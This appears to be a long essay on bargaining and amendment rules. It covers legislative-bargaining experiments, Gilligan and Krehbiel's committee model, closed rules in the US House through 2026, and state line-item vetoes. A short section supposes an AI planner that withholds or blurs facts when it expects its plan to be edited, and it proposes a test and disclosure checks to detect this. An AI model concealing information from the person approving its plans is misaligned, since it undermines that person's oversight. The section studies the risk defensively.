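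Later experiments mostly varied other features of the game. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018. They found that proposers usually build the smallest winning majority, ask for more than they offer others, and get agreement without delay. Morton's earlier closed-rule experiment with Diermeier, by contrast, had found no sign of proposer power. Experience and communication move results closer to the theory. After a rejection, however, members retaliate against the failed proposer and that proposer's supporters, contrary to the assumption that they ignore the past. The prospect of retaliation gives proposers another reason not to ask for too much.

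*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey, casts some doubt on the rule-of-thumb explanation. It describes an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa (2017) that varied the discount factor. About 90% of votes fitted the theory's rule that members accept any share at least as large as what they can expect if bargaining continues. In the first experiment, that expected amount was $4 under the closed rule, close enough to the $5 equal share that a student might have been using either rule for many offers.

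The comparison between open and closed rules still appears to rest largely on eight sessions with forty students. These sessions are good evidence that the right to amend makes small groups divide money more equally, but they provide little evidence about legislatures with hundreds of members, where the theory predicts the worst delays.

### A single approver instead of a majority

The most general result, that a proposer who faces amendment has to offer more, also holds for a single approver, and the effect is larger. Suppose one proposer and one approver divide a sum of 1, and both get nothing if the approver rejects the offer. If the approver can only accept or reject, the proposer can in theory keep almost everything. If the approver can amend the division, and the amended version takes effect one round later with δ = 0.8, the approver can be sure of 0.8, so the proposer can keep only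 0.2. In the group of five, the right to amend lowers the proposer's share only from 0.68 to 0.52, because a supporter who refuses the offer may not get to make an amendment.

If the proposer may amend the amendment in turn, and the approver may answer that, a single approver gets much less than with the last word, but still more than with a right only to reject. Whoever makes an offer must leave the other side as much as it could get by waiting and making the next offer, so the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ), or 0.56.

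Other results depend on a group having to approve the plan. A proposer can leave out a large minority only if a majority is enough, so a lone approver can't be left out this way. Group members may also compete for a place in the plan, which a lone approver doesn't have to do. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Agranov and Tergiman found in 2014 that proposers took more when members could exchange private messages before the proposal, because the other members underbid one another to get into the majority. For a lone approver, seconding a plan is also no different from voting for it. The approver can amend the plan, and so has no reason to accept it merely because someone else has already supported it.

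A couple who must both approve a renovation fall in between. Neither can outvote the other, so the proposer needs the consent of both. The survey reports that groups of three took longer to decide when everyone had to agree than when a majority was enough, although the theory predicts no delay in either case. Free discussion helped the groups that needed unanimity decide faster and divide more equally, but in majority groups it helped the proposer.

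Some evidence suggests that a single approver without a right to amend is less vulnerable than the theory implies. In two-person experiments, as Frechette and colleagues note, people who can only accept or reject consistently reject offers below 30% to 40% of the sum, although refusing leaves them with nothing. Proposers expect this and typically offer around 40%, so a right to amend adds less. But people may be less willing to refuse a useful plan than an insulting split of cash, especially if they can't tell how much better the plan could have been.

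Delay is the biggest difference between a group and a single approver. In a group, the proposer doesn't know who will get the chance to amend and would have to give up too much to satisfy everybody. A single approver is certain to get that chance, so a well-informed proposer can offer just enough to prevent an amendment and avoid delay. If the proposer misjudges the approver, the approver will amend only if the better plan is worth the wait. In a group, the member who amends gains a larger share while the others bear most of the loss from waiting, so a right that each member would want to use can leave all of them worse off.

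## What the approver loses when a proposer expects to be amended

The proposer of a plan often knows more about the subject than the approver, who learns a good deal from the plan itself. A proposer who expects the approver to use that information to amend the plan may pad the draft to allow for cuts, and may also reveal less. An approver with an unlimited right to amend can therefore end up worse off than one who has given up that right.

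Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this argument to explain why the US House, which sets its own procedure by majority vote, often forbids itself to amend what its committees propose. In their model, nobody knows at first what a policy will do. The committee can find out, but this takes effort. The House can see whether the committee has studied the matter, but it cannot see or verify what the committee found. The committee wants a somewhat different outcome from the House, and the House knows how different. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal, so both dislike uncertainty. The House chooses an open or closed rule before the committee starts work, and keeps to its choice.

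### A worked case

Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate the model with farm subsidies. Suppose the "right figure", the subsidy the House would choose if it knew everything, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how farm incomes would change without a subsidy. The committee has learned the right figure and always wants a subsidy 0.1 above it.

Under the open rule, the committee's bill is only advice, because the House can change the figure to any other, as in Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of a biased adviser. If the House believed the committee's figure, a committee that knew the right figure was 0.5 would claim 0.6. The House expects this, so it can't believe an exact figure. The committee can credibly convey only whether the right figure is above or below 0.3. The House then sets the subsidy at the middle of that range, which is 0.15 if the figure is below 0.3 and 0.65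 if it is above. When the right figure is exactly 0.3, the committee wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The committee prefers 0.15 when the right figure is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which range the figure is in.

The House's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no advice and always chose 0.5. If it let the committee decide, the subsidy would always be 0.1 too high, but the loss would be only 0.010. Amending removes the committee's bias from the outcome, but the House loses about three times as much because it lacks the committee's full information. A loss of 0.031 is the best that advice can achieve here, but the model also has an equilibrium in which the committee conveys nothing and the House ignores it.

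If the committee wants 0.3 more than the House, the ranking reverses and the House does better to keep the decision. Advice conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, so the House guesses 0.5 and loses 0.083, whereas it would lose 0.090 by letting the committee decide. The ranking switches at a bias of about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, also concludes that organisations in general do better to hand the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty.

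The table adds two intermediate arrangements, explained below.

| Arrangement | Approver's loss at bias 0.1 | Approver's loss at bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Approver amends freely after advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Approver accepts or rejects, status quo 0.5 | 0.015 | At most 0.083 |
| Proposer decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Proposer decides, up to a ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |

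### Why a vote to accept or reject can do better than amendment

In the equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel describe, with a bias of 0.1 and a status quo of 0.5, the House loses 0.015 under a take-it-or-leave-it vote. When the right figure is below 0.4 or above 0.8, the committee proposes what it wants. The House can work out the right figure by subtracting 0.1 from the proposal, but it can't amend the bill, and it accepts because the status quo would be worse. The committee therefore loses nothing by revealing the right figure.

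The vote works less well when the right figure is between 0.4 and 0.8. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the House prefers the status quo to a subsidy 0.1 too high, so the subsidy stays at 0.5. If it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the committee proposes 0.9 whatever the exact figure, and the House accepts. The House would accept 0.8 if it could be sure that the right figure was 0.7, but the committee would also propose 0.8 when the right figure was 0.6.

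The power to refuse thus gives the committee some reason to be vague, but less than the power to amend does. The House's loss under a vote therefore falls between its losses under free amendment and delegation. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. At a bias of 0.3, the House does better with a vote than with either alternative. It would lose 0.090 by delegating but only 0.083 by refusing every bill. It can reduce the loss further by accepting bills below 0.5, because a committee that wants much more than the House does will propose so little only when the right figure is very low.

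A veto can also stop an agent from going ahead with low-quality projects. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* shows that when a veto does this, and such projects are common enough, it beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict.

Part of the loss under the vote arises because the House cannot promise to accept a bill that it will later want to refuse. If it could, it would lose less by accepting any figure up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 0.9 with a bias of 0.1, and 0.7 with a bias of 0.3. The last row of the table shows the resulting losses, which are the lowest in each column. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes a more general case for the closed rule. If the approver can commit in advance to a probability of vetoing each possible proposal, no other procedure in the model, including free amendment, does better.

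Such promises are hard to keep. Once the House can infer from a bill for 0.3 that the right figure is 0.2, it would like to amend the bill to 0.2. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the House makes its restraint credible by giving procedural powers to the Speaker, the Rules Committee and party leaders. A single approver who promises not to amend usually has nobody to enforce the promise, and a proposer who doubts it will be vague anyway.

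### Who pays to find out

The example so far assumes that the committee already knows the right figure. If it has to study the matter first, the prospect of amendment can also deter it from studying. With a bias of 0.1, the committee would accept a loss of up to 0.053 to learn the right figure under the open rule, and up to 0.088 under the closed rule, where it can use what it learns to set a subsidy nearer its own ideal. If studying means a loss of 0.07, the committee does it only under the closed rule, and the House loses 0.015 under that rule instead of 0.083 under the open rule.

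If the committee would study the matter under either rule, it doesn't need a closed rule as an inducement, and the House gains from one in this equilibrium only if the bias is below about 0.16. With a larger bias, the closed rule may still be worth having if the committee would not do the study without it. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the House should keep its right to amend when the committee's preferences are very far from its own. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) reports data on House votes that fit this pattern, with a closed rule less likely the more biased a bill's sponsor was.

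### Two experts who disagree

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the result depends on whom the approver can consult. If the committee's members lean in opposite directions, the House can learn everything under an open rule, while the closed rule always wastes some information. If they lean the same way, every rule wastes some information, but the closed rule wastes less. Krishna and Morgan find that in this second case the House gains more from the added information than it loses from the biased outcome, however far apart the committee and the House are. This is a stronger conclusion than Gilligan and Krehbiel's.

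Two opposed experts help because each can expose the other. Suppose one wants 0.1 more than the House and the other 0.1 less, and the House sets the subsidy at 0.5 whenever their reports differ. If the right figure is 0.8, both experts prefer 0.8 to 0.5, so neither gains by contradicting a truthful report. If it is 0.6, the expert who wants less would like exactly 0.5 and can get it by disagreeing. The House therefore loses information only when the right figure is between 0.3 and 0.7. Its average loss falls to 0.005, half the loss from letting one expert decide, and it keeps its right to amend.

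Gilligan and Krehbiel gave this solution in a later paper, in 1989. Krishna and Morgan reduced the loss to zero by having the House respond to each possible disagreement in the way that best deters it. This is difficult for the House, which has to work out a different response for every pair of conflicting reports.

Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, find that when a committee only passes on information from a lobbyist, the best rule depends on the lobbyist's bias.

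### A laboratory test

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested these predictions on 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In each round, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed it to the students playing experts. The student playing the approver did not see the number, but earned more the closer the final decision came to it. The experts earned more if the decision was 10 above or below the number or, in other sessions, 20 above or below it. Each session lasted 30 rounds, with new groups every round.

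Some approvers heard from one expert, who wanted a higher figure, and could choose any figure. Others heard from two experts with opposite biases. Some approvers in this second group could also choose any figure, while the rest had to choose between the first expert's proposal and a status quo of 50, with the second expert's report to guide them. The table gives the average squared distance between the decision and the number. The one-expert predictions come from Crawford and Sobel, and the two-expert predictions come from Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model.

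| Arrangement | Bias 10, predicted | Bias 10, observed | Bias 20, predicted | Bias 20, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, free choice | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two experts, free choice | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
| Two experts, accept or reject | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

The results for one expert matter most for a lone approver. The experts revealed much more than the theory allows, as is common in such experiments, and the approvers mostly followed their advice. With a bias of 10, the approver's loss was less than half the prediction. If the experts had decided alone and always chosen their ideal figure, the loss would have been about 93 with a bias of 10 and 347 with a bias of 20. These losses are slightly below the squares of the biases because no decision could exceed 100. Delegation would still have been better than free choice, but by much less than the theory predicts.

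With two experts, approvers also did better when they could choose freely. The difference was marginally significant with a bias of 10 (*p* = 0.057 on a one-sided test) and not significant with a bias of 20, where the theory had predicted that the vote would do better. The vote introduced bias without a detectable gain in information. With a bias of 10, the decision matched the first expert's ideal figure about 60% of the time and the approver's about 3%.

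The second expert helped less than expected. If both experts had simply asked for their own ideals, their reports would have been 20 apart with the smaller bias and 40 apart with the larger. The reports were actually 48 and 75 apart on average. Approvers who received two very different reports sometimes ignored both and chose 50, which Battaglini and colleagues call the confusion effect. As a result, adding the second expert did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

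These comparisons rest on four independent groups for each arrangement and bias, so they could easily miss a moderate difference. They also depend somewhat on the format, because in another treatment, where the second expert could report a range instead of a single number, the loss under the vote with a bias of 10 fell to 75, below the 94 for free choice. Battaglini and colleagues did not test a vote on a single expert's proposal, so the experiment does not show whether a lone approver would gain by giving up the right to amend. Their experts also learned the number for free, so the experiment does not test the argument about who pays to find out.

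### Checking and disclosure

The case for the closed rule weakens if the approver can check the proposer's claims. Suppose the House could find the right figure itself at a loss of 0.005. It could then amend the bill accurately and lose nothing more. With a bias of 0.1, checking and amending would beat every arrangement in the first table as long as the loss from checking was less than about 0.009.

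Making the committee publish its evidence could work even if it can leave some out, provided it can't forge evidence and the House knows what it has studied. A committee that wants a larger subsidy will publish evidence that the right figure is high, so if it publishes nothing, the House will infer that the figure is low. A committee with evidence for a middling figure therefore does better to publish it too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower figure. Disclosure also gives the committee more reason to study the matter, because it too gains from a better-informed decision. With a bias of 0.1, it would bear a cost of up to 0.083 to do so, compared with 0.053 when it can only give vague advice. However, the committee may be able to pretend it never studied the matter, and the House then can't tell whether it is hiding evidence of a low figure or has no evidence.

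### When the argument would apply to an AI planner

An AI planner can easily have more information than the person who approves its plan, as when a coding agent has just read thousands of files. But the argument holds only if the planner also aims for a different outcome than the person does, and withholds or blurs information because it expects an edit. If it discloses just as much whether or not it expects an edit, a person who can edit has the same information as one who can only accept or reject, and can make better use of it.

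It is unclear whether language models have settled preferences about how someone else's plan should turn out. A planner may leave out a relevant fact by mistake, and an edit made without that fact may do harm. But that is a reason to ask the planner more questions, which a planner with nothing to hide has no reason to evade. The argument about the effort of research is also less convincing for a language model, because a committee spends its own time on research, whereas a model's effort depends on its training and on how much computing the operator pays for.

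The same remedies apply to AI planners, with some changes. A person can often check a planner's claims by opening the file or running the code, and can require the planner to list what it examined, which makes it harder for it to pretend it never looked at something relevant. A second opinion is easy to get, but a second copy of the same model probably has the same bias as the first. In theory, full disclosure is guaranteed only when the advisers have opposing biases.

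A direct test would give a planner the same task many times, telling it in half the runs that the person can edit the plan and in the other half that they can only accept or reject it. The planner's materials would include facts that favour a different plan, and the experimenter would count how often the planner reports them. If it reports fewer when it expects an edit, the person faces the trade-off that Gilligan and Krehbiel describe. Even then, it would make sense to try checks and required disclosure first, because giving up the right to edit would restore the proposer's advantage.

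## Amendment rules in the US House of Representatives

Before taking up most contested bills, the US House of Representatives, the subject of Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, decides whether its members may amend them. The majority party's leaders act as the proposer, because they largely control which bills reach the floor and in what form. The approver is any majority of the members. Bargaining theory predicts that amendments would reduce the leaders' advantage, and over the past decade leaders of both parties have stopped letting members amend bills freely.

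### What a special rule decides

Uncontroversial bills usually go straight to a vote that requires a two-thirds majority. Most others need a special rule, a resolution written by the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate on a particular bill, including which amendments members may offer. Nine of the committee's 13 members come from the majority party, and the Speaker, who leads that party in the House, picks them. The full House must adopt the special rule by a simple majority before it takes up the bill.

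The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* describes four standard kinds of special rule. Under an open rule, members can offer any amendment that complies with the House's general rules. A modified-open rule is almost as permissive, but may require members to publish their amendments in advance or offer them within an overall time limit. Under a structured rule, members submit their amendments to the Rules Committee and can offer only those it selects. According to the Congressional Institute's *Special Rules for Major Bills*, some structured rules instead close one part of a bill to amendment and leave the rest open. Under a closed rule, the only possible amendments are those from the committee that handled the bill.

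In older records, a "closed" rule did not always mean take-it-or-leave-it approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Rules and Options for Regulating the Amending Process* explains that the Rules Committee called a rule closed even when the minority could propose an amendment through a motion to recommit, which sends a bill back to committee.

The special rule itself normally comes to a take-it-or-leave-it vote. After debating it, members vote on a motion called the previous question, which ends the debate and prevents further amendments to the rule, according to the House Rules Committee's *About the Committee on Rules*. Members who want to allow amendments to a closed bill must therefore defeat that motion or reject the rule, and if they reject the rule the House cannot take up the bill.

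### The record since 2011

The House last used a fully open rule in 2014, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills* (2026). Leaders allowed a few modified-open rules in 2016 and one in 2023. In 2025 the Rules Committee issued 95 closed rules, and members could offer no amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor. The previous Congress had set a record with 115 closed rules over its full two years. Roll Call's *House Republicans Break Record for Closed Rules in Single Congress* (2018) reported 58 closed rules in 2017, then a record for a single year.

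These totals count measures, and one resolution often covers several. In May 2026, for example, the House voted 208 to 207 for a single resolution that closed three bills to amendment (Legilist 2026), which counts as three closed rules by this method. The House Rules Committee's *2025 Year in Review*, the majority's own summary, reports that the House adopted only 32 rules in 2025 and puts the number of measures at 106. Bloomberg Government's figures imply about 113. If 106 is the right total, the closed share was about 90%.

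Some of these measures left members little to amend. The majority's summary lists 25 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a federal regulation by passing a resolution whose wording the Act prescribes. If all 25 had closed rules, leaving them out would cut the count from 95 to 70, but about 80% of the remaining measures would still have had closed rules.

Bloomberg Government also calculated what share of the amendments submitted to the Rules Committee never got a vote because the committee blocked them.

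| Period | Majority party | Share of submitted amendments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2018 | Republican | 58% |
| 2019–2022 | Democratic | 54% |
| 2023–2024 | Republican | 68% |
| 2025 | Republican | 80% |

The majority's figures for 2025 agree. The committee processed 3,706 amendments and allowed 730, or 20%.

The table probably understates how much freedom members have lost. It leaves out amendments offered under the open rules of the early years, because members didn't have to ask the committee first, and it leaves out amendments that members never submit. The majority doesn't ask for amendments when it plans a closed rule. House Rules Committee Democrats' *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025) reports that the majority made no such request for 85% of measures in 2025.

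However, the blocked share can also rise because members file more amendments than the House has time to debate, even when leaders allow as many as before. Members submitted about 2,000 amendments in 2011–2012 and more than 8,600 in 2023–2024, partly because the House Rules Committee had gone digital and no longer required paper copies. The committee's *Survey of Activities of the House Committee on Rules* (2025) reports that the House considered more amendments in 2023–2024 than in the previous four years combined. This Republican claim is compatible with the higher blocked share in the table, because members submitted so many more amendments. The same defence doesn't work for 2025, because Bloomberg Government's figures imply that the committee allowed almost twice as many amendments a year in 2023–2024 (roughly 1,400) as in 2025.

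The committee publishes its full survey only at the end of each Congress, so the complete figures for 2026 are due in early 2027. The House has continued to adopt closed rules. In March 2026 it adopted one covering four measures, by 214 votes to 210, according to Legilist (2026).

### The majority's reasons and the minority's complaint

Republicans mostly defend closed rules by pointing to their narrow majority. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, told Bloomberg Government that the margin forces them to be "extremely careful" about which bills and amendments come to a vote. Chip Roy, a Republican on the committee, said a clearly partisan bill will get a closed rule when the majority is only three seats, and that Democrats would do the same. Leaders also use closed rules to meet deadlines and to keep out amendments from more extreme members. They attribute part of the recent increase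 in closed rules to bills that members cannot amend or did not try to amend. The lack of attempts is a weak explanation if the committee never asked for amendments.

Democrats complain that members have to take or leave what the leaders give them. By their count, the Rules Committee under Speaker Mike Johnson has blocked 89% of Democratic amendments, 64% of bipartisan ones and 54% of Republican ones. But they concede in their report that closed rules are "not inherently bad", since both parties use them to protect carefully negotiated compromises. When Democrats last held the House, from 2019 to 2022, they allowed no open rules, and about half of their rules were closed.

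Foxx's argument implies that some of the blocked amendments might pass. With so small a majority, a few Republicans could join the Democrats and change a bill against the leaders' wishes, and a right to amend matters most in that situation. But leaders may also close a bill to amendments to spare their members an awkward public vote on one that would fail anyway. The Republican survey accuses the previous Democratic majority of grouping amendments for this purpose. Some closed rules may therefore have no effect on what passes.

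These reasons are all unlike Gilligan and Krehbiel's, which was that a closed rule rewards committees for studying a subject. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that closed rules and control by the leadership remove committees' incentive to work out bipartisan compromises. According to the Democratic report, dozens of measures also reached the Rules Committee without going through the usual process. A closed rule can hardly encourage a committee to study a bill that the leaders have taken away from it.

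### Refusing the rule

A majority that dislikes a closed rule can vote it down. For two decades after November 2002, the House rejected no special rules, and members of the majority who voted against one could expect punishment. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, it rejected nine, according to the Democratic report. Roll Call's *These House votes were once routine. Now they’re nail-biters* (2026) reports that at least one Republican voted against 18 rules in 2025.

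Many of these rebels wanted something other than the right to amend. In January 2026 Zach Nunn, a Republican from Iowa, agreed to support a rule after Johnson promised him a meeting about ethanol with a cabinet member. The rule passed 214 to 213. Like the Oregon voters who faced a school closure, a member who would like to amend a bill but prefers it unamended to no bill has good reason to vote for a closed rule.

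Members can still win a specific change by rejecting a rule. In February 2026 the leaders proposed a rule for three bills and added a provision that would have blocked votes on ending President Trump's emergency tariffs until July 31. Three Republicans joined the Democrats to reject the rule, 217 to 214. The Rules Committee then met again and removed the provision, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The three Republicans could not strike the provision themselves, but they got the same result because the leaders wanted the bills more than the provision.

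In June, by contrast, the rejection of a rule stopped a defence bill and a spending bill, and the leaders gave up on finding a replacement and sent the House home early, as Roll Call's *Recess to start early in House after GOP frustration boils over* (2026) reports. The leaders still lacked enough Republican votes in September, when five Republicans opposed another rule and it passed only because two Democrats supported it, according to Roll Call's *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by* (2026).

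### Whether the rules change what passes

It is harder to tell whether restrictive rules change the content of legislation, because nobody can observe the same bill under two rules. Monroe and Robinson (2008), in *Do Restrictive Rules Produce Nonmedian Outcomes?*, looked for an effect in the final votes on bills in the 101st to 108th Congresses (1989 to early 2005). They used each vote's estimated cut point, which is the point on a left–right scale, built from members' voting records, that best separates those who voted for the bill from those who voted against it.

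If members vote for whichever outcome is closer to their ideal, the cut point lies halfway between the bill and the status quo. In the base example, the status quo is 0, and we can let the median member's ideal be 40 and the leaders' be 100. When members can amend freely, the bill ends up at 40, the cut point is 20, and everyone with an ideal above 20 votes for the bill. When they cannot, the leaders bring a bill at 80, the cut point moves to 40, and the bill only just passes. A restrictive rule that helps the majority party should therefore move the cut point towards that party's side, by half as much as it moves the bill.

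Monroe and Robinson found that results under restrictive rules were biased towards the majority party, as the setter model predicts. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because leaders choose the rule to suit the bill. Roy explained that clearly partisan bills will get closed rules. Bills under closed rules may therefore differ from other bills in ways that would affect their cut points under any rule.

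Differences in the status quo can also make cut points misleading. A cut point of 30 could come from a bill of 60 that replaces a status quo of 0, or from a bill of 40 that replaces a status quo of 20. The first bill is well on the leaders' side of the median member, while the second is exactly what that member wants. If every bill ended up at 40, but leaders used open rules when the status quo was 0 and closed rules when it was 20, the cut points would be 20 under open rules and 30 under closed rules. Closed rules would then seem to favour the majority, even though the choice of rule had no effect on the bills.

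The leaders' choices could also hide a real effect. They gain most from a closed rule when the status quo is bad for the median member, as it is at 0. Suppose they use a closed rule when the status quo is 0 and an open rule when it is 30. The closed-rule bills end up at 80, with a cut point of 40, and the open-rule bills at 40, with a cut point of 35. The cut points differ by only 5, although the closed rule moved each of its bills by 40. Researchers therefore need to compare bills with similar status quos, but it is difficult to place the status quo on the same scale as the members. More recent data cannot settle the matter because the House has had no open rules since 2014.

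Wiseman and Wright (2008) give another reason for caution by showing that the median member of the House is consistently close to the median member of the majority party, which they attribute to elections. Legislation that suits the median member will therefore look partisan even if members can amend it freely. The finding also limits how much the majority could gain from a closed rule. If its leaders want 50 and the median member wants 40, they can gain at most 10. The finding is less of a problem for comparisons of open and restrictive rules within a single Congress, because the median member stays nearly the same.

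Magleby, Monroe and Robinson (2018), in *Amendment Politics and Agenda Setting*, found that when leaders allow amendments, these make bills more moderate but do not defeat the majority's control over what reaches the floor. The majority keeps this control because the leaders hold back bills they are not willing to see amended, so members can moderate only the others.

Under a structured rule, the leaders also choose the amendments, so the effect on a bill depends partly on whose amendments they allow. Some of the members who have recently got the most amendments to the floor are hardliners. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican in the conservative Freedom Caucus, sponsored about 335 amendments in 2023–2024 and got about 140 of them to the floor, more than any other member in a single Congress in 15 years. Such amendments may not moderate bills as much as those of earlier decades did.

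Members can bypass the leaders' control of the floor with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill if 218 members sign it. This comes close to a right to write a rival plan. According to the Democratic report, eight petitions reached 218 signatures in 30 years, six of them under Johnson. One concerned tax credits that reduce the cost of health insurance. Four Republicans signed it only after the Rules Committee had blocked every Republican amendment on the subject, and in January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension of the credits over its leaders' opposition.

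## The line-item veto and what it can change

Once both houses of Congress have passed a bill, the president can only sign it or veto the whole bill. Most state governors also have a line-item veto, which lets them strike single items and sign the rest. The legislature proposes the bill and the governor alone decides whether to approve it, so using the line-item veto does not require a majority.

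### The forms of the veto

*The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown, 2012) counts 44 states where the governor can strike items, 30 of which allow it only on appropriations bills, which authorise spending. The Congressional Research Service, quoted in Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*, counts 43. Ten of those also let the governor lower an amount, though Pew's *Govs enjoy quirky veto power* puts that number at a dozen. Counts also differ slightly for the "amendatory" veto, which lets a governor send a bill back with suggested changes.

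| Form | What the governor may do | States |
|---|---|---|
| Item veto | Strike a whole item and sign the rest | 43 or 44 |
| Reduction veto | Strike an item or lower its amount | 10 to 12 |
| Wisconsin's partial veto | Strike words and digits within an item, or lower its amount | 1 |
| Amendatory veto | Return the bill with suggested changes | 7 or 8 |

Wisconsin has its own row because, according to the Associated Press (2025), it is the only state where a governor can change the meaning of a spending bill by striking words, numbers and punctuation.

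### Why a power to cut helps only some governors

In the base example, let the legislature be the proposer and the governor the approver. A governor who can reduce amounts will cut a bill for 80 to 40, but one who can only strike items will leave a single item at 80. ALEC's *Item-Reduction Veto Constitutional Amendment*, a model law from a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states, defends the reduction veto on these grounds. Limiting the governor to striking items also gives the legislature a reason to merge them.

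Neither power lets a governor raise a figure, so a governor who wants 40 cannot get it if the legislature wants 10 and passes 10.

The amendatory veto can raise a figure because it lets the governor propose a new one. The governor could return the bill for 10 and suggest 20, which is no worse for the legislature than 0. But this works only if the bill dies when the legislature refuses. If the legislature can send back the original bill, the governor will sign it, preferring 10 to 0.

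Striking words that restrict spending can also give a governor more choice in how to use the money. Legislatures often attach conditions to appropriations, and Abney and Lauth (2002), in *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion*, report that some governors have used the item veto against such conditions. If a grant is for rural roads only, a governor who can strike "rural" can spend the money on any road.

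### What an override does

Legislatures can usually override a line-item veto by a three-fifths or two-thirds vote, and the item then becomes law as passed. If the override fails, the rest of the bill becomes law without the item, as Oklahoma Policy Institute's *Line-Item Veto* explains for Oklahoma.

Suppose the median member of the legislature wants 100, but the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority wants 70. If the bill is for 70, that member will vote to undo any cut, so 70 becomes law. If the legislature passes 90 instead, the governor can cut it to 51. That member prefers 51 to 90 because 51 is slightly closer to 70, so the override fails. The legislature therefore does best to pass 70, and the governor's power to reduce is weaker than it first appeared.

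A governor who can only strike items has even less power. If the legislature passes 100 and the governor strikes it, the deciding member will vote to restore it, because 100 is closer than 0 to the 70 that member prefers. In Alabama and Arkansas, a majority of the elected members can override a veto, according to The Book of the States' *The Governors* (2019). The median member then decides, and even a governor who can reduce amounts can do little more than delay the item and draw attention to it.

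### How often the item veto adds anything to an ordinary veto

When a bill has only one item, striking that item is the same as vetoing the bill. With several items, a line-item veto can change the outcome. Suppose there are no overrides, and the legislature wants 40 for schools and 40 for a new road, while the governor wants 40 for schools and nothing for the road. A governor who must accept or reject the whole bill will accept it, because the unwanted road is no worse than losing the money for schools. A governor with an item veto will strike the road and keep the school money. But if the governor had wanted 30 for the road, the item veto would change nothing, because the governor would prefer a road at 40 to no road.

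The item veto therefore matters when a bill contains something that the governor would reject on its own but will accept to get the rest. Carter and Schap (1990) argued in *Line-Item Veto* that it differs from an ordinary veto only in "select settings", and even then only slightly. An ordinary veto can sometimes achieve the same result, as when President Gerald Ford vetoed a military bill because of a clause on base closures and Congress soon passed a nearly identical bill with that clause changed.

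Brown reached similar conclusions about when the item veto matters, but disputed that such cases are rare. He simulated 100,000 trials for each number of issues, placing the governor's ideal, the legislature's ideal and the status quo at random on each issue. The item veto left the governor better off in 50.5% of trials with two issues and 75.3% with three. With two issues, it raised the governor's average gain over the status quo by 38% and lowered the legislature's by 22%. When Brown instead drew the positions from scores based on votes in Congress, the governor's gain rose by between 34% and 36%.

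These results depend heavily on the status quo being random. Existing policy is often the product of earlier bargaining, so it may already lie between what the governor and the legislature want. If it does on every issue, the item veto does not help the governor in Brown's model. Any change on a single issue that helps one side then hurts the other. The legislature can still offer a trade across issues, but it will choose one that leaves the governor no better off.

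Budgets are a more promising case for the item veto, because appropriations lapse and both sides usually want some spending rather than none. Without it, the more a governor values the rest of the bill, the larger the unwanted item they will accept. If the governor wanted 400 for schools and the bill provided it, the legislature could add a road costing up to 400. Vetoing a whole budget may also shut down the state government, while striking an item leaves the rest in force. Brown's estimates therefore seem more believable for large budgets than for ordinary laws, although researchers studying actual state budgets have had trouble finding strong effects.

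Even governors with an item veto cannot always separate a bill's contents. In 2008, Utah's legislature put 14 policy changes into a single bill that included essential appropriations, which prevented the governor from vetoing the least popular changes. Opponents sued under the state constitution's rule that a bill may cover only one subject. Brown counts 41 states with such a rule, explicit or implied, and it can have much the same effect as an item veto.

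Separating the items can also prevent a useful trade. Suppose the governor wants 40 for schools and nothing for the road, and the legislature wants the reverse. If each side's loss is the straight-line distance from its ideal on a graph of the two amounts, a bill with 20 for schools and 20 for the road gives both sides a loss of about 28, compared with 40 if nothing passes. But a governor with an item veto would strike the road and keep the schools. The legislature likes that less than no bill, so it passes nothing. The governor would do better to promise not to use the veto, if the legislature could trust the promise. Brown's governor never loses this way, because his legislature takes the whole gain from any trade.

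### Wisconsin's 402-year increase

Since 1930, Wisconsin's constitution has let the governor approve an appropriation bill "in whole or in part". Other states' constitutions refer to items, but Wisconsin's courts have interpreted "part" to include text much smaller than an item, such as single words and digits.

In 2023 Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, proposed a budget that would have raised the limit on school districts' revenue by $350 per pupil in the first year and $650 in the second, with further increases to match inflation, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025). The Republican legislature passed increases of $325 for each of the school years 2023–24 and 2024–25, and nothing after that. Evers could not write in a larger amount. Instead he struck words, digits and punctuation so that the dates read "2023–2425", which allows an increase of $325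 per pupil every year for 402 years.

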